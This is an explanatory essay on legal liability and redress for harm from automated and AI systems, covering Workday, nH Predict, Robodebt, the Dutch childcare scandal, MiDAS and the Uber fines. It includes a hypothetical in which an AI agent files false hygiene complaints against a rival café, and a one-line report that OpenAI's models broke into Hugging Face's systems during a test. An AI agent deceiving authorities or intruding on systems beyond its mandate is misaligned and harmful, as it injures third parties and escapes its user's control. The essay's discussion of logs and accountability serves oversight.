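Derek Mobley sued Workday, a software vendor, rather than the employers that used its software. He is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, and he says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 without success. In one case he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Another employer turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

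American laws against job discrimination mainly bind employers, and in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that these laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one, meaning a person or company acting on the employer's behalf. The agent here would therefore be Workday, not its software. The court held that a vendor can be an employer's agent if employers give it a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting candidates. This applies whether the vendor uses people or software for the work.

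The court did not extend this to every supplier. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet company has no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools participated in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

During the hearing, the judge described a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. If the law did not reach the vendor either, nobody would be liable for deliberate racial discrimination. This is a strong argument for the agency theory because it doesn't depend on the vendor being richer or easier to sue than the employer.

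But the ruling only let the case proceed, and at that stage the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged nothing to show that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. His main remaining claim was *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever its purpose. Workday was the common factor in Mobley's rejections, whereas a hundred rejections from one employer might have suggested a problem with that employer.

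The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley at first, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an executive order of April 2025 directed it to stop relying on disparate impact. Private claimants can still rely on it. Workday argued that the federal age law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two appeals courts have taken that view. The judge disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had also ruled that Workday must face claims under California law and a claim that its software used signs such as employment gaps to screen out disabled people, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports.

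### Who has the evidence against Workday

In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants over forty to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November 2026 in which Workday tried to break up this group and prevent wider classes that could include millions of people.

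Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenged". It said that two companies had built the three disputed features, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of the people who joined the case.

Such evidence would have to come largely from Workday and its customers, because an applicant receives only a rejection or no reply at all. Workday has tested its software for bias, but in June the judge ruled that lawyer-client privilege protects the results, so the claimants have to show discrimination without them. Their expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not include it.

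Workday also argued that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections from both groups of employers, so their accounts can't show whether the features made rejection more likely. Finding out would require comparing success rates by age, with and without each feature.

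No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she requires applicants to pursue their claims separately, the agency theory will still be available to them, but few could afford to use it.

### The EU's new rules on defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes claims much easier for people physically injured by faulty software, though it would not have helped Moffatt or Mobley. It expressly includes software and AI systems, and applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless.

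In an invented example, a hospital buys triage software that sends home a man who is having a stroke. He sues the vendor, and the case proceeds roughly as follows:

1. He presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The court can then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets.
2. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the software was defective. It presumes the same if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
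3. Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused his injury if the injury is of a kind typical of that defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes either point excessively difficult to prove, he only has to show that it is likely.

The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. Breaches of the AI Act could help the patient at step 2, mainly once the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect.

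The directive also deals well with firms that blame each other. If a defective language model made the triage software defective, the patient can claim his whole loss from either the vendor or the model provider, and the two firms can settle their shares between themselves. Neither firm can exclude its liability to him by contract. The vendor also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

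A deployer such as the hospital is not liable under the directive merely for using a defective product, although it may count as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies the software. Otherwise, the patient would need to bring a negligence claim against the hospital under national law. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

Its biggest limitation is that it covers only death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. According to the preamble, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Pure economic loss means losing money without any injury or damage to property, as when someone doesn't get a job, a loan or a benefit. If a wrong refusal left a diabetic without insulin, she might be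 able to claim for the resulting illness and any wages she lost because of it, but she would have to use another law to claim for the refusal itself.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped with some of those other claims. It would have applied to harm that national law already recognised, potentially including discrimination and financial loss. Unlike product liability, it would have required the claimant to show fault, but it would have made this easier in two ways.

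Courts could have ordered providers and deployers to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. If a claimant proved that a company was at fault and that the system's output had harmed her, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused the output, provided this was reasonably likely.

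Thornhill's applicant might have used the proposal to obtain the date recorded by the screening vendor. If the vendor had neglected a legal duty to test its tool, she would not have needed an engineer to trace how that neglect affected her score. Under the proposal, she would still have had to show that national law compensates people for losing a job opportunity.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. European discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. The withdrawal therefore does the most harm to people whose files contain ordinary errors, because they can't point to a protected characteristic and may have no practical way to get the evidence.

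### Agents that harm strangers

AI agents can harm people who have never dealt with the user, the vendor or the model provider. Suppose a restaurant owner tells an agent to attract more lunchtime customers. The agent sends the council 20 false hygiene complaints about the café next door, inspectors close it for three days, and the café loses €2,400.

The café has no contract to enforce. The Product Liability Directive does not help because the café is a business and its loss is purely financial. Many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for such losses. Claims for deliberately spreading falsehoods usually depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and the restaurant owner knew nothing about the complaints. If a waiter had sent the complaints while working for her, she might well have been liable even if she had supervised him carefully.

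In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should judge AI programs by objective standards of behaviour and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. For the café, a court would then ask whether a reasonable person would have sent those complaints, without having to look for a guilty mind in either the software or its user.

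The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Someone in the café's position could then pursue a company with far more money than the restaurant. A lot would depend on whose intention counts, because if the restaurant owner had asked for false complaints, the developer could say that the agent did what its user intended. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

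### Identifiers, logs and reversible transactions

Before the café can sue, it has to find out that an agent sent the complaints and who was using the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines real-time monitoring, logs of agents' activity, and *agent identifiers*, which would let other parties know that they are dealing with an agent and which one it is.

An agent's identifier could work like a car's number plate. The council would see a code on each complaint, and the agent's provider would know which customer it belonged to. The café could then ask a court for the customer's name, and the restaurant owner would not have to identify herself to everyone her agent contacts. But people who run their own models could leave the code out, so the scheme works only if councils, banks and websites refuse or restrict unidentified agents.

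The AI agent's log should record the owner's instruction, the model version, the actions the agent took and any that the owner approved. It would show whether the owner asked for false complaints or the agent decided to make them unprompted, which could decide who pays. The provider should keep a copy, because an owner who expects a lawsuit has a reason to delete theirs. But a full log may contain private messages and business plans, so it would be safer to keep it sealed until there is a dispute.

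*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also discusses *rollbacks*, which undo an agent's actions. A bank could hold an agent's large payments for 48 hours, and the seller could wait until the hold ends to send the goods. Without limits on reversals, buyers might blame their agents whenever they regretted a purchase, so the bank could allow a reversal only during the hold, or only when the log shows that the agent exceeded its instructions.

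Rollbacks are much less useful outside payments. Even if the council withdraws its closure order, the café has still lost three days of lunch sales. For actions like these, it is better to check beforehand, for example by requiring the user's approval before an agent accuses anyone of breaking the law.

### Developer liability or deployer liability

The best argument for making developers and vendors liable is that they can often prevent the same harm far more cheaply. Suppose 300 employers use the screening tool that misreads dates, and at each employer it wrongly excludes ten applicants a year, who lose €1,000 each. Finding the fault would cost each employer €20,000, but the vendor could find and repair it for €200,000.

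If only employers are liable, each faces €10,000 in claims but would have to spend €20,000 to avoid them, so none of them looks for the fault. If the vendor is liable for all 3,000 exclusions, it faces €3 million in claims and has a strong financial reason to repair the fault. Employers could demand the repair through their contracts, but none of them knows about the fault.

The case for deployer liability is that many mistakes come from how the software is used. An employer might set an absurd cut-off or use a tool designed for English CVs on Polish ones. The vendor may never find out, while the employer could prevent the harm just by reading the instructions. The deployer also chose to use the system, can stop using it, and is usually the only organisation the affected person can name, as in Moffatt's case.

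Developer liability is harder to justify for general-purpose models. Their developers cannot foresee every use, and those that release a model's weights for anyone to download can't monitor the copies or take them back. Broad liability could also lead developers to charge more or forbid useful applications. These objections are weaker when a model does something its user neither requested nor could reasonably have expected, because the developer is then in the best position to prevent it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, they were in a test that OpenAI was running, so OpenAI was both developer and deployer.

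For most decisions about people, the fairest arrangement is for the deployer to be liable to the affected person first and then recover the money from whichever supplier caused the error. That person gets a remedy without having to investigate the supply chain, and the firm that can fix the error still bears the cost. If the deployer can't pay, the affected person should also be able to sue the supplier directly. People harmed by an AI agent they had no dealings with need a direct claim against the developer more often, because they may never find out who deployed it.

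Either form of liability prevents harm only if enough people claim. If 5% of the 3,000 excluded applicants recover their €1,000, the vendor pays €150,000, which is less than the €200,000 repair. The repair saves the vendor money only if more than one in 15 applicants succeed, and few people will hire a lawyer to recover €1,000.

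## Group claims and repairing harm to many people

The 3,000 job applicants in the last example, who lost €1,000 each, could sue far more cheaply together because they would have to prove only once that the software was faulty. Suppose experts charge €60,000 to show that the screening tool misreads dates, and showing that the fault affected a particular applicant costs another €100. If the claim has a 60% chance of success, an applicant suing alone would spend €60,100 for an expected €600. If applicants split the experts' fee, each contributes an expected €500 towards it after paying the €100 for her own proof, so the claim breaks even at 120 people.

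In general, a shared claim is worth bringing when

*n* > *F* / (*p* × *L* − *v*)

where *n* is the number of claimants, *F* is the cost of proving the common fault, *p* is the chance of success, *L* is each person's loss and *v* is the cost of proving one person's loss. The formula assumes that *p* × *L* is larger than *v*. If each applicant had to prove that she would have got the job, at a cost of €800, every new claimant would add more cost than expected compensation. Group claims therefore work best when one fault causes small, similar losses to many people. Someone who was evicted after a wrong refusal may do better with her own case.

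### Who can bring a group claim

| Route | Who brings it | Whom it covers | What it can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| US class action | An affected person whom the court accepts as a representative | In a claim for damages, everyone in the class who doesn't opt out | Damages or an order to change a practice |
| US collective action | A worker or job applicant, under certain employment laws | Only people who opt in | Lost pay and other remedies under those laws |
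| EU representative action | A consumer body that a member state has approved | Consumers; each state chooses between opt-in and opt-out | An order to stop, compensation, repair or a refund |
| Complaint by an association under the GDPR | A non-profit active in data protection | Usually people who have authorised it | A regulator's or court's order; compensation where national law allows |
| UK super-complaint | A body that the government has designated | Consumers in a market, not named individuals | A published response and perhaps an investigation |

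In an American class action for damages, a judge must first certify the class, checking that it has enough members, that the representative's claim is typical, and that shared questions outweigh individual ones. A collective action, such as the age discrimination claim against Workday, is easier to start but leaves out anyone who never hears about it or doesn't reply.

The EU's Representative Actions Directive has applied since June 2023. It covers breaches of many EU laws, including the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and now the AI Act, but only when a business has harmed consumers. It could help a bank's customers, but probably not rejected job applicants or people refused a state benefit. Claimants who live outside the country where the case is heard always have to opt in.

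Associations can also complain to a data protection authority on people's behalf, as one did for French drivers in a dispute with Uber. Compensation is harder to get on others' behalf. The UK Supreme Court ruled in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) that a claimant could not recover a uniform sum for millions of iPhone users without showing what each had suffered.

A super-complaint doesn't win compensation directly, but it can lead to it. In 2005 the charity Citizens Advice made one about payment protection insurance, which banks had sold to many people who didn't need it or couldn't use it. The regulator had to publish a response within 90 days. Years of investigations and litigation followed, and firms paid customers more than £38 billion.

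Group claims can also be expensive for the people they help. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court approves $12m funder commission in franchisee settlement* (2026) reports that in an unrelated Australian case brought by franchisees, deductions left group members with about 44% of the payout. At that rate, each of the job applicants would keep €440 of her €1,000, which would still leave her better off than if nobody had sued.

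### The claim over UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before ending his coverage. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate leads a proposed class action against the insurer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, over a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need.

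The complaint alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2% of the denials and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The 90% is the overturn rate on appeal, though people often quote it as the tool's error rate, which is unknown because nobody has checked the other 99,800 decisions. The low appeal rate is the stronger argument for a class action, since the class could include patients who never appealed. According to Payerchin, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, the class could have involved thousands of people in 21 states when the claimants sued in November 2023.

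The claimants have since lost several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. Two claims remain, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies in contracts. UnitedHealthcare said in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, and the claimants say an algorithm did so instead. They can win on that point without proving that nH Predict's estimates were inaccurate. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

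UnitedHealth asked the US District Court for the District of Minnesota to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. The court refused, so the claimants can look for evidence about the whole proposed class. In March, the court's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents going back to 2017 on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, how the company rewarded staff, and what its internal AI board had reviewed. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code, rules or underlying data. The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the subsidiary behind the tool.

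The claimants' main theory of loss is that every member overpaid for insurance that didn't include the promised human decisions. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) sets out this theory and an alternative, compensation for the breaches themselves. Overpayment is easier to calculate for a whole class because nobody has to examine each patient's medical needs. But it would probably give a family like Lokken's much less than they paid for a year of care. UnitedHealth also responded to the overpayment theory by adding a defence based on the *filed-rate doctrine*, under which courts generally don't second-guess prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

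By early December 2026, the court had not certified a class. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), issued in May, gave the claimants until 31 December to request certification and UnitedHealth until March 2027 to oppose it. The case would be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began. Those dates may slip, because on 1 September the court allowed the new defence, gave the claimants an extra month for their expert evidence and asked both sides to propose other extensions (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

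### Recourse, repair, reparation and prevention

Even a successful group claim may repair only part of the harm. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four kinds of redress. They use "recourse" to mean stopping a harm, which differs from its meaning in machine learning.

Suppose the benefits authority wrongly stops a woman's $250 monthly payments for four months because its software counted her wages twice. She pays her rent late and borrows money for food, which costs her $150 in fees and interest.

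| Response | Purpose | What the authority would do |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Stop the harm | Restart her payments |
| Repair | Return her to her earlier position | Pay the missing $1,000 and correct her file |
| Reparation | Compensate her for what repair leaves out | Pay the $150, and something for the distress |
| Prevention | Stop the harm from happening in the first place | Fix the double counting and test future versions on people who change jobs |

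Authorities often stop at the second row because they can work out back pay from their own records. When they do, the woman is still $150 worse off and the software is unchanged.

Hopkins and colleagues argue that redress depends on whether it is achievable and whether the necessary parties agree to it, or someone can compel them. In their hypothetical hospital, an update to a speech-to-text model makes it worse at transcribing medical terms for doctors with certain accents. A separate tool that uses the transcripts to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, then misjudges patients' risk. Replacing the sepsis tool might not help, because the new one might rely on the same transcripts. If one company owned every component, it could fix the problem more easily but would have less incentive to admit fault or pay compensation. The parties must also first recognise that harm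 has occurred, which took years in three large public scandals.

Of the three systems, only the Dutch tax authority's used machine learning. Its self-learning model helped choose which families to investigate. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system ran on fixed rules.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare payments depend on what people earn each fortnight, but the tax office holds annual figures. From 2015, the government divided annual income by 26 and compared the result with what people had reported. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The system would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 each time she truthfully reported earning nothing. Unless she could disprove this, often with payslips several years old, the government would treat her as owing a debt.

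The Australian government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In November 2019 it conceded in a test case that one of these debts was invalid, and in May 2020 it announced refunds. A class action settlement in November 2020 added A$112 million in compensation for roughly 400,000 people, about A$280 each before legal costs.

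A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told the commission that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. The inquiry uncovered evidence of what officials had known, which the claimants' lawyers used to reopen the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, over four times the earlier sum.

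A court approved the new settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. About 125,000 people are due compensation (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*), so the settlement averages A$3,800 per person before any deductions. The group's litigation funder has appealed over its own share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

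Parliament also had to stop the payments from reducing recipients' current benefits, which could happen if the payments counted as income. The law exempting the payments, listed in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), passed its final Senate stage on 17 September.

The first serious warning came in late 2014, before the scheme started, when government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way was not consistent with the law. The proposal that went to ministers in 2015 left out this advice and said that no new legislation was needed. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that the debts had no legal basis. The department accepted the result for each person but did not appeal, though an appeal might have produced a published ruling that applied to everyone. In 2018 a law firm reached the same conclusion as the 2014 advice, and the department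 left the firm's report in draft. People with authority over the scheme had repeated chances to stop it, but acting on the advice would have meant admitting that the savings they had promised were unlawful.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive an allowance towards childcare and pay the rest themselves. For years, the tax authority demanded the entire allowance back if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share. For example, if a mother received €10,000 and could not account for €500 of her own payments, she would owe the full €10,000. Officials also labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters, often on very little evidence, and then refused them ordinary payment plans.

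From 2013, the self-learning model scored applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The model made certain families more likely to be investigated, particularly because it used nationality. But much of the harm would have happened without it, because officials and the all-or-nothing rule turned small mistakes into ruinous debts, and some of the worst cases began with investigations of childcare agencies and had little to do with the model.

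Appealing did not help most parents, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the families. Managers set the memo aside. The national ombudsman also recommended compensation that August, but officials continued to defend individual cases in court, where the rule favored them. A parliamentary inquiry learned of the memo only when it had nearly finished its work in 2020. The government resigned in January 2021.

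Repairing the harm has been slow and expensive. The government initially set aside about €500 million, but the estimated cost had passed €7 billion by 2023. The government offered every recognised victim at least €30,000, and a fuller assessment to those who had lost more. About 69,000 parents had applied by the end of 2023. Staff had to reconstruct files that were sometimes more than ten years old, and many parents went to court because officials missed the deadlines for deciding their claims. In December 2024, Palmen became the junior minister in charge of the repair.

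### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013 and let it decide fraud cases without human involvement. The system compared workers' claims with employers' records and sometimes spread quarterly earnings evenly across weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual earnings. It then sent workers a questionnaire, often to online accounts they no longer checked. If they didn't answer in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud. They then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

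| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These figures come from the agency's own review, not from appeals. Nearly half of the findings in the second row were wrong despite human involvement, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

Legal clinics noticed the pattern in 2014, when people who had no idea why they owed thousands of dollars began asking for help. Judges reversed many of the findings on appeal, but each ruling settled only one case. The agency had cut roughly a third of its staff, and the fund that received its penalties grew from about $3 million to more than $150 million in five years. The agency therefore had few people to investigate the problem and a financial reason not to. It stopped issuing fully automated findings in August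 2015, after a federal lawsuit.

By 2017 Michigan had reversed about 44,000 findings and refunded some $21 million. In a separate class action, the plaintiffs had to establish that people could sue the state for damages when it violated their constitutional rights. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could, and the state settled for $20 million that October, seven years after the claim began.

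### Automatic payments or claim forms

Michigan and Australia could calculate most refunds from their own records, as the benefits authority could with its double-counted wages. That makes automatic payment the better choice, and staff can correct thousands of files with one calculation.

A claim form is more useful for losses that don't appear in government records, such as the car a parent sold to pay a false debt. The authority can send the refund automatically and use the form only for further losses, so that complicated claims don't delay the refund.

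Requiring proof for compensation can exclude people whom the original system harmed. If a scheme like Robodebt falsely accuses 1,000 people, 700 might find their old payslips and clear their names. The other 300 are left with false debts because they have no payslips, so a compensation scheme that also requires payslips will turn nearly all of them away. The same would happen if Michigan compensated only people who answered another letter sent to an old account, or if the Dutch government asked parents for the receipts they had already lost.

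A fairer scheme would presume that people qualify if the authority's records show that it used the faulty method on them, unless the authority proves otherwise. The scheme could accept a believable account as evidence of further losses. A Dutch foundation, SGH, does something similar. Parents tell their story, and SGH applies standard amounts to each kind of harm instead of requiring a receipt for everything.

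Larger payments justify more checks for fraud, provided that the authority's staff do most of the searching for evidence. If 1,000 people claim $500 each and 5% of them are lying, the authority loses $25,000. Checking every claim at $100 each would cost $100,000, so it would be cheaper to check a sample. At €30,000 a claim, the same 5% would cost €1.5 million, and thorough checks would be worthwhile.

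### Flat sums or assessed losses

Paying everyone a flat sum is fast and spares people from describing a painful experience to another official, but assessing each person's loss is more accurate. Suppose a fault at the benefits authority cost 900 people $500 each in fees and interest, while another 100 lost $20,000 each because they were evicted. Paying everyone the average loss of $2,450 would give most people nearly five times what they lost and leave each evicted person $17,550 short.

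Assessing all 1,000 cases at $1,500 each would add $1.5 million to the $2.45 million in compensation. The authority could instead pay everyone $500 immediately and assess only those who say they lost more. If 200 people ask for an assessment, the authority spends $300,000 on assessments, saves $1.2 million, and still pays everyone the right amount. If 900 ask, the saving falls to $150,000 and the people who were evicted join a long queue.

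The Dutch scheme had this two-step structure, but a queue still formed. Its flat €30,000 payment was generous to parents with small debts but too low for many who had lost homes or businesses, so a great many claims still needed a full assessment. A two-step scheme should therefore assess the most serious cases first and make interim payments to people whose assessments will take months.

### State funds and compulsory insurance

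Governments paid for all three repairs, but a private company may go bankrupt before it has compensated everyone. A state fund can still pay victims, including people who don't know which company harmed them. The American vaccine injury programme is an example. It is financed by a tax on each vaccine dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, and people with listed injuries don't have to prove that the vaccine caused them or that the manufacturer was at fault.

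A fund for AI would need a similar list, which is harder to write for wrong refusals than for injuries with a known medical pattern. The fund could also weaken companies' incentives to be careful, because all of them would pay for one company's mistakes. Raising the levy for companies whose systems cause more claims would reduce this problem. If the government caused the harm, an independent body should decide the claims, since victims have little reason to trust the department that accused them.

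Compulsory insurance keeps more of the cost with the company responsible. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed requiring it for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for certain other harm. Insurers could charge careless companies more and refuse to cover untested systems.

Insurance works less well when many customers depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a €1 million claim in a year. If their faults are unrelated, the insurer pays about €10 million in an average year, and usually between €4 million and €16 million. If they all use one model and any fault affects all of them at once, the average is still €10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. Few insurers could survive that year, and the ones that could would charge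 high premiums to cover the risk.

The two designs can be combined. Private insurers would pay claims up to a fixed limit, and a state fund, financed by a levy on companies that sell or use AI systems, would cover the rest. Many countries have a similar arrangement for road accidents, in which a guarantee fund compensates people hit by drivers who are uninsured or can't be traced.

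## Harm that crosses borders

A guarantee fund can pay people harmed by an AI system, but it can't recover the money from a company that no local court or regulator can reach. Three problems arise when a company and the people it harmed are in different jurisdictions. The people have to find the authority that can handle their case. That authority has to make a company abroad obey its decision. And sometimes two authorities both claim the right to set the rules.

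### The French drivers' complaint against Uber

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily closed the accounts of European drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspected frauds included taking unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed.

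In France, 171 drivers took their complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights group, which filed a complaint with CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates LDH's complaint to 2020 and says LDH added to it in 2021. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers obtain their data, dates it to 2019 in its press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026).

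CNIL could receive the complaint but not lead the investigation, because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. Under the GDPR's lead-authority system, often called the one-stop shop, a cross-border case proceeds as follows:

1. The person complains to an authority at home, which passes the case to the authority where the company has its main European base.
2. This lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the authorities in the other countries concerned.
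3. They have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the disagreement.
4. The lead authority issues the decision to the company, and the home authority informs the complainant. If they reject the complaint, the home authority issues the rejection, so the complainant can challenge it in a local court.

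The drivers' complaint led to three fines:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | LDH complains to CNIL |
| April 2021 | The Dutch authority starts investigating |
| December 2023 | €10 million fine for failing to inform drivers properly |
| July 2024 | €290 million fine for sending drivers' data to the United States unlawfully |
| August 2026 | €824,990,000 fine for automated decisions and insufficient information about them |

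Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million* gives the 2021 date, which refers to the investigation behind the second fine. The latest fine is for breaching the GDPR's ban on certain solely automated decisions. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that it is about 46% of the maximum fine, which is 4% of Uber's worldwide turnover of roughly €44.5 billion.

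Uber called the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that humans reviewed those accounts before closing them permanently, and that it had never automated permanent closures. The Dutch authority disputes the last claim, saying the software permanently removed some drivers with persistently low ratings. Uber also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

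The GDPR requires authorities to consider how many people a breach affected, so Uber's argument about numbers has some merit. But the figure covers only one year out of about four and excludes everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The Dutch authority has not published a total either, according to Rijo, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the fine is proportionate.

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* that Uber is also appealing the €290 million fine.

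### What a single lead authority gains and costs

Under this system, the drivers didn't have to find a Dutch lawyer or write to a Dutch regulator. It also produced one decision for the whole European Union, so Uber can't keep a practice in Portugal that it has had to give up in France. An authority with power over Uber only in France might have achieved much less.

The main drawback was delay, as about six years passed between the complaint and the decision on automated suspensions, which had deprived the drivers of their income. A group of British and Portuguese drivers who went to court in Amsterdam in 2020 had their appeal judgment by April 2023, but they needed lawyers, and the judgment settled only their own cases.

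The system also concentrates work in the few countries where large technology companies have their European headquarters. In February 2020, Ireland's authority opened an inquiry into Google's use of location data, and it fined the company €403 million in September 2026. If one authority is short of staff or reluctant to act, people in 26 other countries have to wait for it.

In 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up these cases. It will apply from April 2027. Authorities will normally have 15 months to investigate, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. Straightforward cases can follow a simpler procedure with a 12-month limit. Authorities will also have to accept complaints on the same terms everywhere, and will be able to close a case early if the company has fixed the problem and the complainant doesn't object.

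If the longest of those limits had applied from April 2021, the Dutch authority would have had until July 2023, and would have missed that date even for the first and smallest of its three fines. Authorities will therefore have to work much faster to meet the new limits, and they may need more staff. The limits cover only the investigation, so a company can still spend years appealing.

### What the drivers received

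CNIL told the complainants about the outcome, and other drivers benefit because Uber has stopped the practice. But the €825 million fine goes to the Dutch state, so the drivers receive none of it. A driver who lost €100 a day for 20 days still has to claim the €2,000 from Uber. The founder of PersonalData.IO told Reuters that it is preparing a class action for compensation.

Some of those claims may be too late. In France and the Netherlands, people usually have five years to sue after they learn of the harm and who caused it. A driver whom Uber suspended in 2019 could have run out of time in 2024, two years before the decision that would best support his claim. He could argue that he didn't know a computer had made the decision to suspend him, and the Dutch authority's finding that Uber gave drivers too little information would help him.

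EU competition law deals with this better by pausing the time limit for cartel victims to claim damages while an authority investigates, and for at least a year after the case is over. The same rule for data protection would let people wait for a regulator's findings without losing their right to compensation.

### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

Uber has offices, customers and income in Europe, so the Dutch state should be able to collect the fine if it survives the appeal. Clearview AI collects photographs of people from the internet and lets police forces search them by face. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had ignored an order. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

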